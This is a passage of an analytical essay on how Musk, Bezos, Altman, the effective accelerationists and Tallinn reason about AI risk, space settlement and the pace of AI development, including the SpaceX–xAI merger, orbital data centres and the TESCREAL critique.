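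Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading AI company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies could keep training models under this proposal, but Amodei asked them to take enough time to make the models safe and let outsiders confirm it.

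Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Musk responded within hours. His whole reply was "Dario is right". Altman also agreed and committed OpenAI to admitting outside evaluators, as Anthropic had done, but Musk made no commitments for xAI.

Musk's agreement is compatible with the speech in August. Someone who races only because others are racing should welcome a deal that slows everyone at once. That would explain why he kept building while he waited for a deal, but not why he made no promise about evaluators. Letting them in would have slowed xAI only a little, and the company didn't need its rivals' permission to do it.

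On 14 September President Trump attacked the idea of slowing down, calling its premise a "sick conspiracy". Three days later, Grech (2026) wrote in *Dario Is Right* that neither Musk nor Altman had defended the position since. On 21 September SpaceX launched Grok 4.7. Deutscher (2026) reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that the model included safety improvements. The release broke no promise, since Amodei's plan allowed new models and Musk had told staff in August that this one was coming. But the endorsement came only nine days before the launch, too late to have changed much about the model.

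Musk was among the executives who met Trump at the White House on 29 September, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). xAI signed the resulting agreement, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

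xAI has therefore gone further than Musk's three words, since it has put its name to the principle of outside evaluation. The accord is voluntary, though, and does not require anyone to slow down. By November, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), then proposed laws that would require such evaluators and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. Laws of this kind would meet Musk's reason for racing, because they would slow his American rivals as well as xAI. Supporting them would also cost him more than agreeing with Amodei did.

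## Rockets and AI in one company: where the money goes

Musk's arguments about safety and racing explain why he might build AI himself. His former partners at OpenAI say he also wanted to use an AI company to pay for a city on Mars.

### The $80 billion city

In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders were discussing how to raise far more money than a non-profit could. Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026) reports the account of the talks that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. Brockman testified that Musk supported turning OpenAI into a for-profit company and thought his business experience entitled him to a majority stake. Musk intended to use the stake to build a self-sustaining city on Mars, for which he said he needed $80 billion. At a meeting that August, he rejected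 a proposed division of shares and stormed out. He said he would withhold new funding until they had sorted things out.

OpenAI had already published the $80 billion figure that January in a blog post, *The truth Elon left out* (2026). OpenAI also wrote that Musk wanted full control because he had been "burned by not having it in the past". When the founders asked about succession, he surprised them by talking about his children controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), the better-than-human AI OpenAI was trying to build.

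Musk, who testified the week before Brockman, did not deny seeking control. He told the jury that "initial control would make sense" if he was providing almost all the money, and that his control would fade as others invested, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026). He called the talks about a for-profit company "brainstorming". Sam Altman agreed that Musk had spoken of needing control only in the early days, but said Musk was unwilling to commit to that in a contract (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)).

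Brockman is not a neutral witness, since Musk was suing him and he has a stake in OpenAI worth almost $30 billion. But his story fits the email in which Musk told a Tesla lawyer, that same year, that he wanted more pay only for the sake of Mars. It also fits an entry in Brockman's private journal from November 2017, which OpenAI quotes in its post. The entry is about a conversation with Shivon Zilis, then Musk's liaison to OpenAI, on where a non-profit could find billions of dollars. Brockman wrote that Musk would not risk his own money because he was "not going to give up on mars", and added that if he really thought AGI would come first and change everything, "then why not?"

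The question is a good one for Musk, who feared that AI could kill everyone. He may have hoped to avoid the choice, since a majority stake in a successful AI company could also pay for Mars. OpenAI was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*). Half of that would pay for an $80 billion city five times over, though later investors would have reduced Musk's share.

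On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The jurors answered only the questions about the deadline, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports, so the court never decided whose account was right. Musk said he would appeal.

### A million satellites

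By then Musk already had another company whose AI business might pay for settling Mars. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that reportedly valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so the valuations are weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid.

In the memo announcing the merger, Musk described the combined company's mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun" in order to understand the universe and extend the light of consciousness (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). He seems to imagine so many solar-powered computers in space that together they would form an enormous mind. The word "sentient" expresses a hope, since nobody knows whether such a mind would feel anything.

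SpaceX's practical plan is to run AI in orbit. It has asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to put up to a million satellites in low orbit, where they would be powered by nearly constant sunlight. Musk argued that power plants on the ground could not meet AI's demand for electricity "even in the near term", and that within two to three years space would be the cheapest place to run AI. He wrote that orbital data centres would "fund and enable" Moon bases that could expand themselves, a civilisation on Mars and eventually a spread into the universe.

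Musk expects each ton of satellite to provide 100 kilowatts of computing, according to Telecompetitor's *SpaceX acquires xAI as Musk eyes space-based data centers*. Launching a million tons a year would therefore add 100 gigawatts. If Starship carries 200 tons per flight, as Musk plans, that would take 5,000 launches a year, or about 14 a day. He also sees a path to launching a terawatt a year from Earth, which would take ten times as many flights. That is nearly six an hour, compared with the hourly launches he describes in the memo.

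Musk called the million satellites a first step towards Kardashev Type II, meaning use of the Sun's full output, though it would be a very small step. He wrote that factories on the Moon could eventually launch 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year and harness "a non-trivial percentage of the sun's power". The Sun gives off about 380 trillion terawatts, so at 1,000 terawatts a year it would take nearly four billion years to capture one percent. If the factories also built more factories, and output doubled every year, it would take about 32 years. Musk's long-term vision therefore depends much more on machines that can reproduce themselves than on rockets.

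The first satellites also pose engineering problems. Computer chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and a vacuum has no air or water to carry it away. *xAI Blasts Off* cites Associated Press reporting that removing the heat would require novel technology. A satellite can radiate heat from panels, but at 60°C a panel facing empty space on both sides gives off only about 1.4 kilowatts per square metre. Musk's 100 kilowatts would need roughly 70 square metres of radiating panel, and the ton also has to include the chips and the solar panels. Radiation in space can also damage the chips, and repairs in orbit are hard.

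The writer Jim Cashel, who has studied the spread of broadband, told Universe Today that the figure of a million satellites was convenient for publicity and the share sale, and "essentially fantasy at this point". SpaceX was making about 70 Starlink satellites a week at the time, and at that rate a million would take 275 years. Musk expects production to speed up once Starship is in service. SpaceX warns investors in its prospectus that its estimates of future markets "may prove to be inaccurate". Almost every company selling shares gives a similar warning, so it is much weaker evidence against orbital compute than the heat and the number of launches.

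### The Moon before Mars

Musk also changed which world he wanted to settle first. Early in 2026 he wrote that SpaceX had "already shifted focus to building a self-growing city on the Moon". The Space Review's *Musk’s Moon mania* quotes his explanation that a city on the Moon might take less than 10 years and one on Mars more than 20.

If the chance to leave Earth might soon disappear, a backup that is ready ten years earlier is an advantage. But a settlement on the Moon would protect people from fewer threats than one on Mars. The Moon is only a few days away, so the trip would not work as a quarantine, whereas the many months of travel to Mars might. A war on Earth could also reach the Moon more easily.

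The Moon is more clearly useful to a computing business. Its gravity is about a sixth of Earth's and it has no air, so an electromagnetic track called a mass driver could launch satellites into space without rockets. Musk told xAI's staff in February that they would need a lunar factory for AI satellites, which would give them more computing power than their competitors, according to a New York Times report relayed by Tesla North's *Musk Wants xAI to Build AI Satellite Factories on the Moon* (2026). He still listed Mars as the next destination after a city on the Moon.

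Musk could have changed the order for either reason, and the two support each other. But the argument he gave xAI's staff was about beating other AI companies, and it would apply just as well if nobody ever lived on the Moon.

### What SpaceX spends and who decides

SpaceX's prospectus lets readers compare the company's capital spending on AI with its spending on rockets, satellites and everything else. Capital spending pays for long-lasting things such as buildings, machinery and chips.

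| Capital spending | 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Everything else | $8.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Total | $20.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
| AI's share | 61% | 76% |

SpaceX recalculated its past accounts as if it had always owned xAI and the social network X. A separate company spent most of the AI money in 2025, so the 61 percent for that year doesn't show that SpaceX's managers chose AI over rockets. Capital spending also leaves out salaries and much of the cost of research, so it may understate the effort going into Starship.

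SpaceX has maintained its spending on rockets while putting most of its new money into computers for AI. At the rate of early 2026, its AI capital spending would reach almost $31 billion over a full year, well over double the 2025 figure. Its other capital spending would come to $9.6 billion, somewhat more than in 2025.

Musk has unusual freedom to change this. Each of SpaceX's Class B shares carries ten votes, and Musk holds enough of them to decide any matter that needs shareholders' approval. Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board. SpaceX intends to use exemptions from some of Nasdaq's rules on how boards supervise a company.

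Founders often say they need control to protect a mission from impatient investors. Musk's shareholders can't outvote him, so he could protect spending on Mars even if it earned nothing for decades. His control also makes it hard to blame investors if that spending never comes, though he still needs cash and lenders, and directors have legal duties.

One of Musk's share awards depends on settling Mars. Reuters reports that in January 2026 the board approved 200 million restricted shares with extra voting power, which Musk will receive only if SpaceX both reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. An AI business could bring SpaceX to that value, but Musk would not get these shares without the colony.

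This gives him a financial reason to build the city, though probably a weak one. By his own estimate, a Mars city is more than 20 years away, and he is 55. His existing shares gain value whenever SpaceX does, whether from a settlement, satellite internet or data centres in Tennessee. The $7.5 trillion condition is six times the company's value at the merger, so even this award gives him a reason to pursue whatever investors will pay most for.

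### Renting computers to rivals

At the time of the merger, money seemed likely to flow from space to AI, rather than from AI to space as it was supposed to. SpaceX reportedly had a profit margin of around 50 percent. xAI, its new AI business, was in financial trouble, according to Martin Peers of The Information, who wrote that there was "no question this move is financially motivated". He thought Musk was counting on investors to rescue xAI, because a start-up without a large advertising business could hardly keep up with Google and Meta.

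A few months later xAI found it could earn money by renting its computers to competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at xAI's Colossus data centres, with a lower rate for the first two months. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reports that SpaceX described this as a way to make money from idle capacity. In June Google agreed to pay $920 million a month through June 2029, or about $30 billion in all, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

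Anthropic then rented much more, and by late September its agreements with SpaceX were worth up to $84.5 billion. By November the maximum had reached $120.5 billion, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). Anthropic expected to have all the capacity in December 2026 and to pay about $3.1 billion a month from then on. Together with Google's payments, that would give SpaceX roughly $48 billion a year, more than one and a half times its annual spending on AI equipment at the early 2026 rate.

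The full $120.5 billion is not guaranteed, because either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that the two current agreements with Anthropic could end as early as April and May 2027. Either side can also leave Google's contract on 90 days' notice after the end of 2026.

These deals seem at odds with Musk's call to build very powerful AI before others do. He believes the winner's values will shape the future, yet he is selling his rivals the chips they most need to win. He helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and his company now supplies Google with about 110,000 of the most sought-after AI chips.

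Chips that Anthropic is using cannot train Grok, but Musk has a possible defence. He wrote in May that the Anthropic deal was a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side, and that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". A short lease would suit a company that expected to need its chips back for Grok, and its rivals would help pay for them in the meantime. But the deal has since grown, and the earliest date for giving notice has moved from August 2026 to January 2027.

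The rentals may also reflect trouble in xAI's own research. 董's *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单，“算力租赁”ARR高达260亿美元* describes important staff leaving and setbacks in development. It cites a report by The Information, based on six people with knowledge of the matter, that xAI spent months training its coding models on answers from Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic cut off access, some engineers reportedly continued using Claude through personal accounts. Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok and said that such methods were common in the industry.

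The memo's argument for orbital compute could be right, but Google's contract for ground-based computing suggests that cheap electricity won't be the reason. Google is paying about $8,400 a month for each chip and its surrounding equipment. If a chip uses two kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs eight cents per kilowatt-hour, its power costs about $117 a month. Free sunlight would save less than 2 percent of the price, and the cost of launching, cooling and replacing the satellite could easily cancel out that saving. Orbit makes commercial sense mainly if companies can't get enough power on the ground at a reasonable price. Musk claims that they can't, but so far his large AI contracts, worth billions of dollars, have been for data centres on the ground.

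### AI for Mars, or Mars for AI?

Musk explains the merger by saying that AI will pay for settlement, and the evidence for this explanation is better than critics often allow. If Brockman's testimony is accurate, Musk wanted to use an AI company to pay for Mars about eight and a half years before the merger, when SpaceX was not about to go public and he had no xAI to rescue. Brockman was trying to make Musk look bad, but he testified that Musk wanted a fortune in order to build a city.

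AI could also help settlement even if it made no profit. A million satellites carrying AI computers would need thousands of Starship flights. With that many launches, engineers could find faults and spread the cost of factories and launch pads over more rockets, which would make trips to Mars cheaper too. This benefit depends on SpaceX putting the computers in orbit, because renting out chips in Memphis requires no launches.

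The opposite explanation is that Musk is using space settlement to attract investors to AI. Data centres are an expensive business with powerful competitors, and investors might pay more for a data-centre company that also plans to settle space. The timing fits, since Musk merged the companies and published his plan about four months before SpaceX sold its shares. Gerut also recounts earlier deals among Musk's businesses, in which Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar company his cousins had founded, and xAI bought X. This history alone would lead a reader to expect Musk to find a reason for SpaceX to support xAI, whatever he thought about consciousness.

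But a good sales pitch can also be sincere, and the timing would look much the same if Musk needed money for both projects. Where the money goes is better evidence than the memo. Capital spending had moved heavily towards AI by early 2026, and SpaceX has since forecast revenue of $300 billion to $500 billion from AI infrastructure once it has 10 gigawatts running. If the purpose is settlement, some of the AI profits should eventually go into things that only settlers need, such as life-support systems and ways to grow food on Mars. If SpaceX keeps putting all of them into more chips, the talk of Mars will look more like marketing.

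At the full rate, Anthropic and Google would together pay SpaceX $80 billion in about 20 months. Much of that revenue will go to chips, electricity and debt. Musk has enough votes to spend whatever is left on a city, but the money depends on his rivals continuing to rent from him.

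## Other founders who reason from a vast future

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has also put a fortune into rockets through his company Blue Origin, and he now helps run an AI company. He hopes people will fill the solar system, but he doesn't argue from the danger of extinction, and he thinks AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it. OpenAI's Sam Altman, the investor Jaan Tallinn and the accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, have all talked about enormous stakes. They disagree mainly about whether people could lose a vast future by hurrying.

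### A thousand Mozarts

In December 2023 Bezos told Lex Fridman that he would love to see a trillion humans living in the solar system, who he reasoned would include "1,000 Mozarts and 1,000 Einsteins" at any given time. He said planets are too small for that many people, so they would live in giant space stations made of material from the Moon and asteroids, which would spin to imitate Earth's gravity. He expects most residents to stay near Earth and visit it the way Americans visit Yellowstone (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jeff Bezos*).

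Musk wants a second home for humanity in case it loses Earth, whereas Bezos mostly wants to protect Earth by moving heavy industry into space. Fortune (2016) quotes him saying that Plan B should "make sure that Plan A works". In a 2018 conversation published by GeekWire, he said that staying on Earth was "not necessarily extinction", because people could defend the planet. His argument doesn't depend on the idea that we may be alone in the galaxy.

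Bezos worries about stagnation. Gizmodo reports a speech in which he asked what happens when unlimited demand meets finite resources, and answered, "Rationing." His concern is justified in the long run. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and if that grew by 3 percent a year, it would exceed all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 300 years. But at the same rate, it would reach the Sun's entire output in about 1,000 years. Moving into space would therefore postpone the limit by about 700 years, after which growth would still have to slow.

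Bezos therefore has much less reason to hurry than Musk. He told Fridman that people could debate when humanity must go into the solar system, but not whether it must.

The argument about Mozarts is weaker. If there is one per billion people, about eight are alive today, and most of them have probably never had a piano lesson. Finding and teaching them would be quicker than building homes for a trillion people.

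Bezos's trillion is a hundred times the number of people Bostrom assumed a star could support in biological bodies. Bezos talks about what a bigger population would create and how interesting its world would be, but he doesn't count the people who would never exist if humanity stayed on Earth, or treat their absence as a loss. Someone could therefore share his hope without accepting the total view.

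Bezos wants people to think further ahead. Inside a mountain in Texas, he is building a 500-foot-tall clock that should tick once a year for 10,000 years. He told Fridman that he thinks humans, but not the United States, will still be here when it runs down.

### Bezos on the dangers of AI

Bezos told Fridman that humans have many ways to make themselves extinct and that AI may help them avoid doing so. He thinks people who worry too much about AI leave this benefit out.

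They should include it, but its size matters. Ord's estimate of the risk from unaligned AI is about three times his combined estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. On those figures, an AI that removed all four dangers would still leave humanity worse off, unless somebody first cut the danger from AI by about two-thirds. Bezos may think Ord's figure for AI is far too high, but he gave Fridman no estimate of his own.

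He also gave Fridman two good reasons for caution. He said, when talking about nuclear weapons, that humans are not mature enough to handle such technologies. He also called large language models discoveries rather than inventions. Engineers know how a Boeing 787 behaves because they designed it, he said, but the models constantly surprise the people who make them.

By 2026 he was comparing AI to things that engineers understand well. In CNBC's *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026), he praises safety rules for bridges, aircraft and medicines, and expects something similar for AI tools eventually. He wants governments to regulate particular uses and not "accidentally outlaw the knife". But a knife does nothing until somebody picks it up. Rules about uses work well against a person who misuses AI, but they may do little about a system that pursues aims nobody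 gave it, and such a system might be dangerous even before anyone sells it for a particular use.

In a May 2026 interview with CNBC (2026), Bezos called people who fear AI "dead wrong". The discussion that followed was mostly about jobs. He predicted a shortage of workers, because cheaper goods would let some two-earner households live on one income, and he warned against hampering AI with regulation too early. None of this addresses the fear that people might lose control of AI, which could happen even if jobs were plentiful.

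### An artificial engineer

Bezos is co-chief executive of Prometheus, which he has backed since late 2024. The company is trying to build what he calls an "artificial general engineer", a set of AI tools for designing and manufacturing physical things. In June 2026 it raised $12 billion at a $41 billion valuation. *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock among the investors.

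Bezos told CNBC that civilisations grow rich through invention, from the plough to the solar cell. A new jet engine can take a thousand people ten years, and he hopes Prometheus could cut that to one year. He thinks language models alone can't do this work, just as reading a thousand books about gymnastics wouldn't make him a gymnast. Prometheus therefore has to create much of its own training data. According to Tiarsmith (2026), in *Such A Funny Idea*, Bezos was saying by November that its tools had designed analogue chips and radios in 12 hours. He thought 10 to 20 people would need months to do the same work.

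Prometheus doesn't make a rival to Grok or ChatGPT, but it could still speed up AI. One of Bezos's examples is ASML, which makes the machines that chip factories need. If ASML could develop new machines faster, AI companies would get better chips sooner. Bezos presents this as a benefit, but it would be a drawback for someone who thinks safety research is already too slow.

Bezos has so far kept his businesses apart. At a conference on 17 November, an interviewer asked whether he would combine Prometheus with Amazon and Blue Origin. He called it "such a funny idea" and said he didn't see it happening "right now".

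### Blue Origin's data centres

Blue Origin nevertheless plans to place data centres in orbit through Project Sunrise. On 7 December 2026 it announced more than $10 billion in new funding, its first from anyone but Bezos, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Jeff Bezos’ Blue Origin raises $10B+ in first outside funding round*. *Blue Origin Raises More Than $10 Billion in First Outside Round* (2026) puts the company's value at more than $140 billion and Bezos's own investment since 2000 at about $30 billion. Some of the new money will go to Project Sunrise.

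Google, which is renting chips on the ground from Musk, has also chosen Bezos' Blue Origin for the first heavy-lift launch of Project Suncatcher, its own attempt to run AI on Google chips in space. Beals (2026), in *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*, calls the project a "long-term moonshot". The launch is due in 2029, according to Reuters' *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026).

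Blue Origin first has to get its large rocket, New Glenn, flying again. In April one failed to put a satellite into the right orbit, and in May another exploded during a ground test. The company hopes to resume flights by the end of January 2027.

Bezos is more cautious than Musk about the timing, for economic reasons that don't require a view about consciousness. He told CNBC in May that data centres in space were realistic, but that two or three years was "probably a little ambitious". He said that energy typically makes up less than 15 percent of the cost of a data centre on the ground, which limits how much free sunlight can save, and that launches would have to become ten times cheaper. He expects energy's share of the cost to rise as chips get cheaper.

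### Altman and the light cone

In 2019, Sam Altman said that a company that built artificial general intelligence might capture "the light cone of all future value". The light cone is everything that events today can ever affect, including all the galaxies that Ord counts as reachable. Altman was explaining why OpenAI had limited its investors' profits. He thought it would be wrong for one group of investors to own so much.

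OpenAI had just created a for-profit company under the control of its non-profit. The first investors could make up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. If a $10 million investment earned $100 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the non-profit would get the other $99 billion. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* explains that OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and that by 2021 Altman was describing them as "single digits".

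In the 2019 plan, OpenAI also wrote that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would drop the caps. Advisor Perspectives (2025) quotes its explanation that the caps "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer do now that there are many. That October, the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, which must consider its mission and other people's interests as well as those of its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit kept control and now owns ordinary shares, so it gains in proportion with other shareholders. The non-profit started with about a quarter of the company.

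OpenAI's explanation is partly convincing, because competition usually lowers profits and passes more of the benefit to customers. But if five companies captured the light cone between them, their investors would still be a tiny part of humanity. The caps might also have mattered much sooner than that. Fortune (2023) reported that a deal with Microsoft in early 2023 put OpenAI on track for a valuation of $29 billion. By the 2026 trial, it was worth $852 billion. An investor who bought in at the earlier price with a single-digit cap would probably have reached that cap by then.

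Altman has been less consistent about space. In a 2025 podcast he wondered whether data centres might end up there, perhaps as a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around the Sun that collects its energy. In February 2026 he called putting them in orbit ridiculous under present conditions. OpenAI then joined Blue Origin's funding round in December. The investment could pay off through ordinary satellite launches, so it doesn't show that Altman has changed his mind about data centres in orbit.

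### The "will of the universe"

*Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, is a movement whose supporters want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. One of its founding texts is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by the pseudonymous writers Jezos and bayeslord (2022). According to Bankless, "Beff Jezos" (a play on "Jeff Bezos") is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI start-up Extropic.

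Jezos and bayeslord begin with thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy, such as sunlight, tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and use up more of that energy. Jezos and bayeslord see life, intelligence and capitalism as successive examples of this tendency. In their view, the universe favours whatever captures more usable energy, so people should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow.

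The physics behind this compares the chance of a process running forwards with the chance of it running exactly in reverse:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(ΔS/k)

ΔS is the entropy the process produces, roughly the amount of energy it spreads out and makes useless, and k is a constant of nature. If ΔS is ten times k, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. This is why some changes are hard to undo. The formula doesn't predict which changes will happen, or how soon. For example, the books in a library would produce a lot of entropy if they burned, but they can sit there for centuries.

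Even if Jezos and bayeslord are right about where the universe is heading, it doesn't follow that people should help it get there. They need a separate argument that this future would be good. A reader replied to the post by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her body's nutrients to return to the soil.

They use Musk's phrase in part of that argument, writing that "the light of consciousness/intelligence" will have to move into something other than biological bodies to reach the stars. Their movement has "no particular allegiance" to biology, which puts them closer to Larry Page than to Musk. By joining the two words with a slash, they treat consciousness and intelligence as the same thing. If the two differ, intelligent machines could reach the stars without being conscious.

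*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* dismisses this danger. It predicts that "zombie" intelligences, which think without feeling anything, would lose out to conscious ones. But conscious minds would win only if consciousness made them more capable, and nobody has shown that it must. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, one critic defends Jezos against the charge that he doesn't care about consciousness, and identifies the claim about zombies as a central point of disagreement. That seems right, because someone who accepted the claim would have much less reason to fear that consciousness would be lost if machines succeeded us.

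### Why accelerationists reject Bostrom's conclusion

Bostrom and the accelerationists both want a civilisation that spreads through space. But by Bostrom's reasoning, even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth a year's delay. An accelerationist who shared his values could therefore oppose that delay only if they were almost certain that a year of extra care would not reduce the risk, or if they believed that waiting would increase it.

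Jezos and bayeslord believe that waiting adds to the danger. They think holding civilisation in a "static equilibrium" would lead to catastrophe, and that central planners can't control anything as complicated as an economy. They prefer competition, citing the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's fitness improves faster when its members vary more.

Their argument is good against a permanent ban or a world government that tries to manage all technology, but much weaker against a pause of a year or two. Their appeal to Fisher is also limited, because natural selection needs a population. When one company fails, others can learn from its mistakes, but humanity has only one civilisation, and no other could learn from its mistakes if an AI destroyed it.

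The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a much larger audience in October 2023 with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He listed Jezos and bayeslord among the movement's patron saints and named existential risk among the ideas he opposed. He argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". But he also insisted that technology serves people, and did not ask them to make way for machines. He wanted more humans, and thought Earth could easily support 50 billion.

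Andreessen is right that delay can kill people, but a disaster caused by haste can kill them too. Bostrom counts both kinds of death in his 2026 paper, and in many of his scenarios a short pause is still best for people now alive.

By 2026 the demand for speed had powerful supporters whose case didn't depend on thermodynamics. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to back candidates friendly to the AI industry. On 15 September 2026 Dario Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown at a conference in San Francisco, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for the opposite. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes Huang's advice: "Run as fast as you can." Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies run on, so Huang had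 a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown. Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* that experts feared the chance to regulate AI in the United States was closing quickly before the midterm elections.

### Tallinn and slowing down

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, came to the same conclusion as Bostrom. He co-founded the Cambridge centre that Musk advised and the Future of Life Institute, which distributed Musk's $10 million gift. He has spent much of his fortune on research into AI risk. In 2023 he signed the institute's letter asking for a six-month pause.

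Tallinn also invested early in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic in 2021. He hoped to support developers who cared about safety, but he later acknowledged that backing another AI company also meant proliferation. His investments can therefore be judged by the same test as Musk's decision to join the AI race. Unlike Musk, Tallinn has consistently argued for slowing down, and he has no space company that depends on AI for funding.

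| | Wants to preserve or increase | On the pace of AI | What he or they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Conscious life, now including digital minds | Has supported both racing and slowing down | Founded xAI and merged it with SpaceX |
| Bezos | Human numbers, talent and energy use, with Earth protected | Warns against early regulation | Funds Blue Origin and co-leads Prometheus |
| Altman | Benefits of AI for everyone | Backed Amodei's call to slow down in 2026 | Built OpenAI, which capped investors' profits and later dropped the caps |
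| Jezos and bayeslord | Intelligence and energy use, in any kind of body | As fast as possible | Started e/acc; Verdon founded Extropic |
| Andreessen | Human population and material abundance | Says delay costs lives | Wrote the manifesto; his firm funds pro-AI politics |
| Tallinn | Humanity's survival and long-term future | Slow down | Funds safety research; invested in DeepMind and Anthropic |

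## Do the beliefs drive the decisions?

Bezos and Musk give different reasons for going to space, yet each now has a rocket company, an AI company and plans for data centres in orbit. This makes it harder to argue that Musk's beliefs about consciousness explain what he does. In a 2024 paper for the journal *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres nevertheless argue that a family of ideologies that includes ideas like his drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

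### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres call this family TESCREAL, after the initials of seven movements.

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to radically enhance human bodies and minds |
| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, from around 1990 |
| Singularitarianism | Expect an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds humans |
| Cosmism | Spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
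| Rationalism | Learn to reason and decide better |
| Effective altruism | Use evidence and reason to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Give great weight to the long-run future |

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, the transcript of a public discussion, Torres describes needing a short name because the same people kept turning up in several movements. Nick Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement and helped found longtermism. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the main organisation for effective altruism.

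*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the paper's historical argument. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton founded eugenics, which tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. Some twentieth-century eugenicists proposed transcending humanity instead of perfecting it, and this idea became transhumanism. In the 1990s, advances in genetics made it conceivable to redesign people within a single generation. The link to AI is partly through Ben Goertzel, a leading modern Cosmist whom Torres credits with naming AGI in 2007. Gebru says he wanted to build AGI to create beings who would no longer be human.

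Gebru and Torres studied the writings of leading figures, histories of eugenics, and investigative reporting on who funds whom. Gebru told the audience that Musk and the investor Peter Thiel had helped fund DeepMind, and that donors in the same circles later put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic. In the paper, Gebru and Torres name Musk, Altman, Tallinn and Andreessen among the billionaires who have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. They also quote discriminatory remarks by prominent members and connect those members' interest in IQ with the older eugenics.

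The funding history is the most persuasive part of the argument that beliefs drive the decisions. Gebru recalls that about ten years earlier, many AI researchers laughed at people who talked as Musk did. An investor who wanted only a reliable profit had little reason to back AGI then, so unusual beliefs probably help explain who started the race. They explain less about who joined later, because once AI was making money, a company could enter without any view about the distant future. Gebru and Torres accept that many people building AGI don't share the ideologies, but they hold that the ideologies drive the race.

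Showing that the beliefs drive the decisions would also require comparing companies whose founders hold these beliefs with companies whose founders don't, because tracing the links among believers can't show how everybody else would have behaved.

The historical origins of the ideas are even weaker evidence. Galton also pioneered the statistics of correlation, and people who use it today don't necessarily share his aims. The discriminatory remarks are more relevant because they are recent. They show prejudice among some members of the movements, but they don't explain why a company trains a larger model.

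### One bundle or several?

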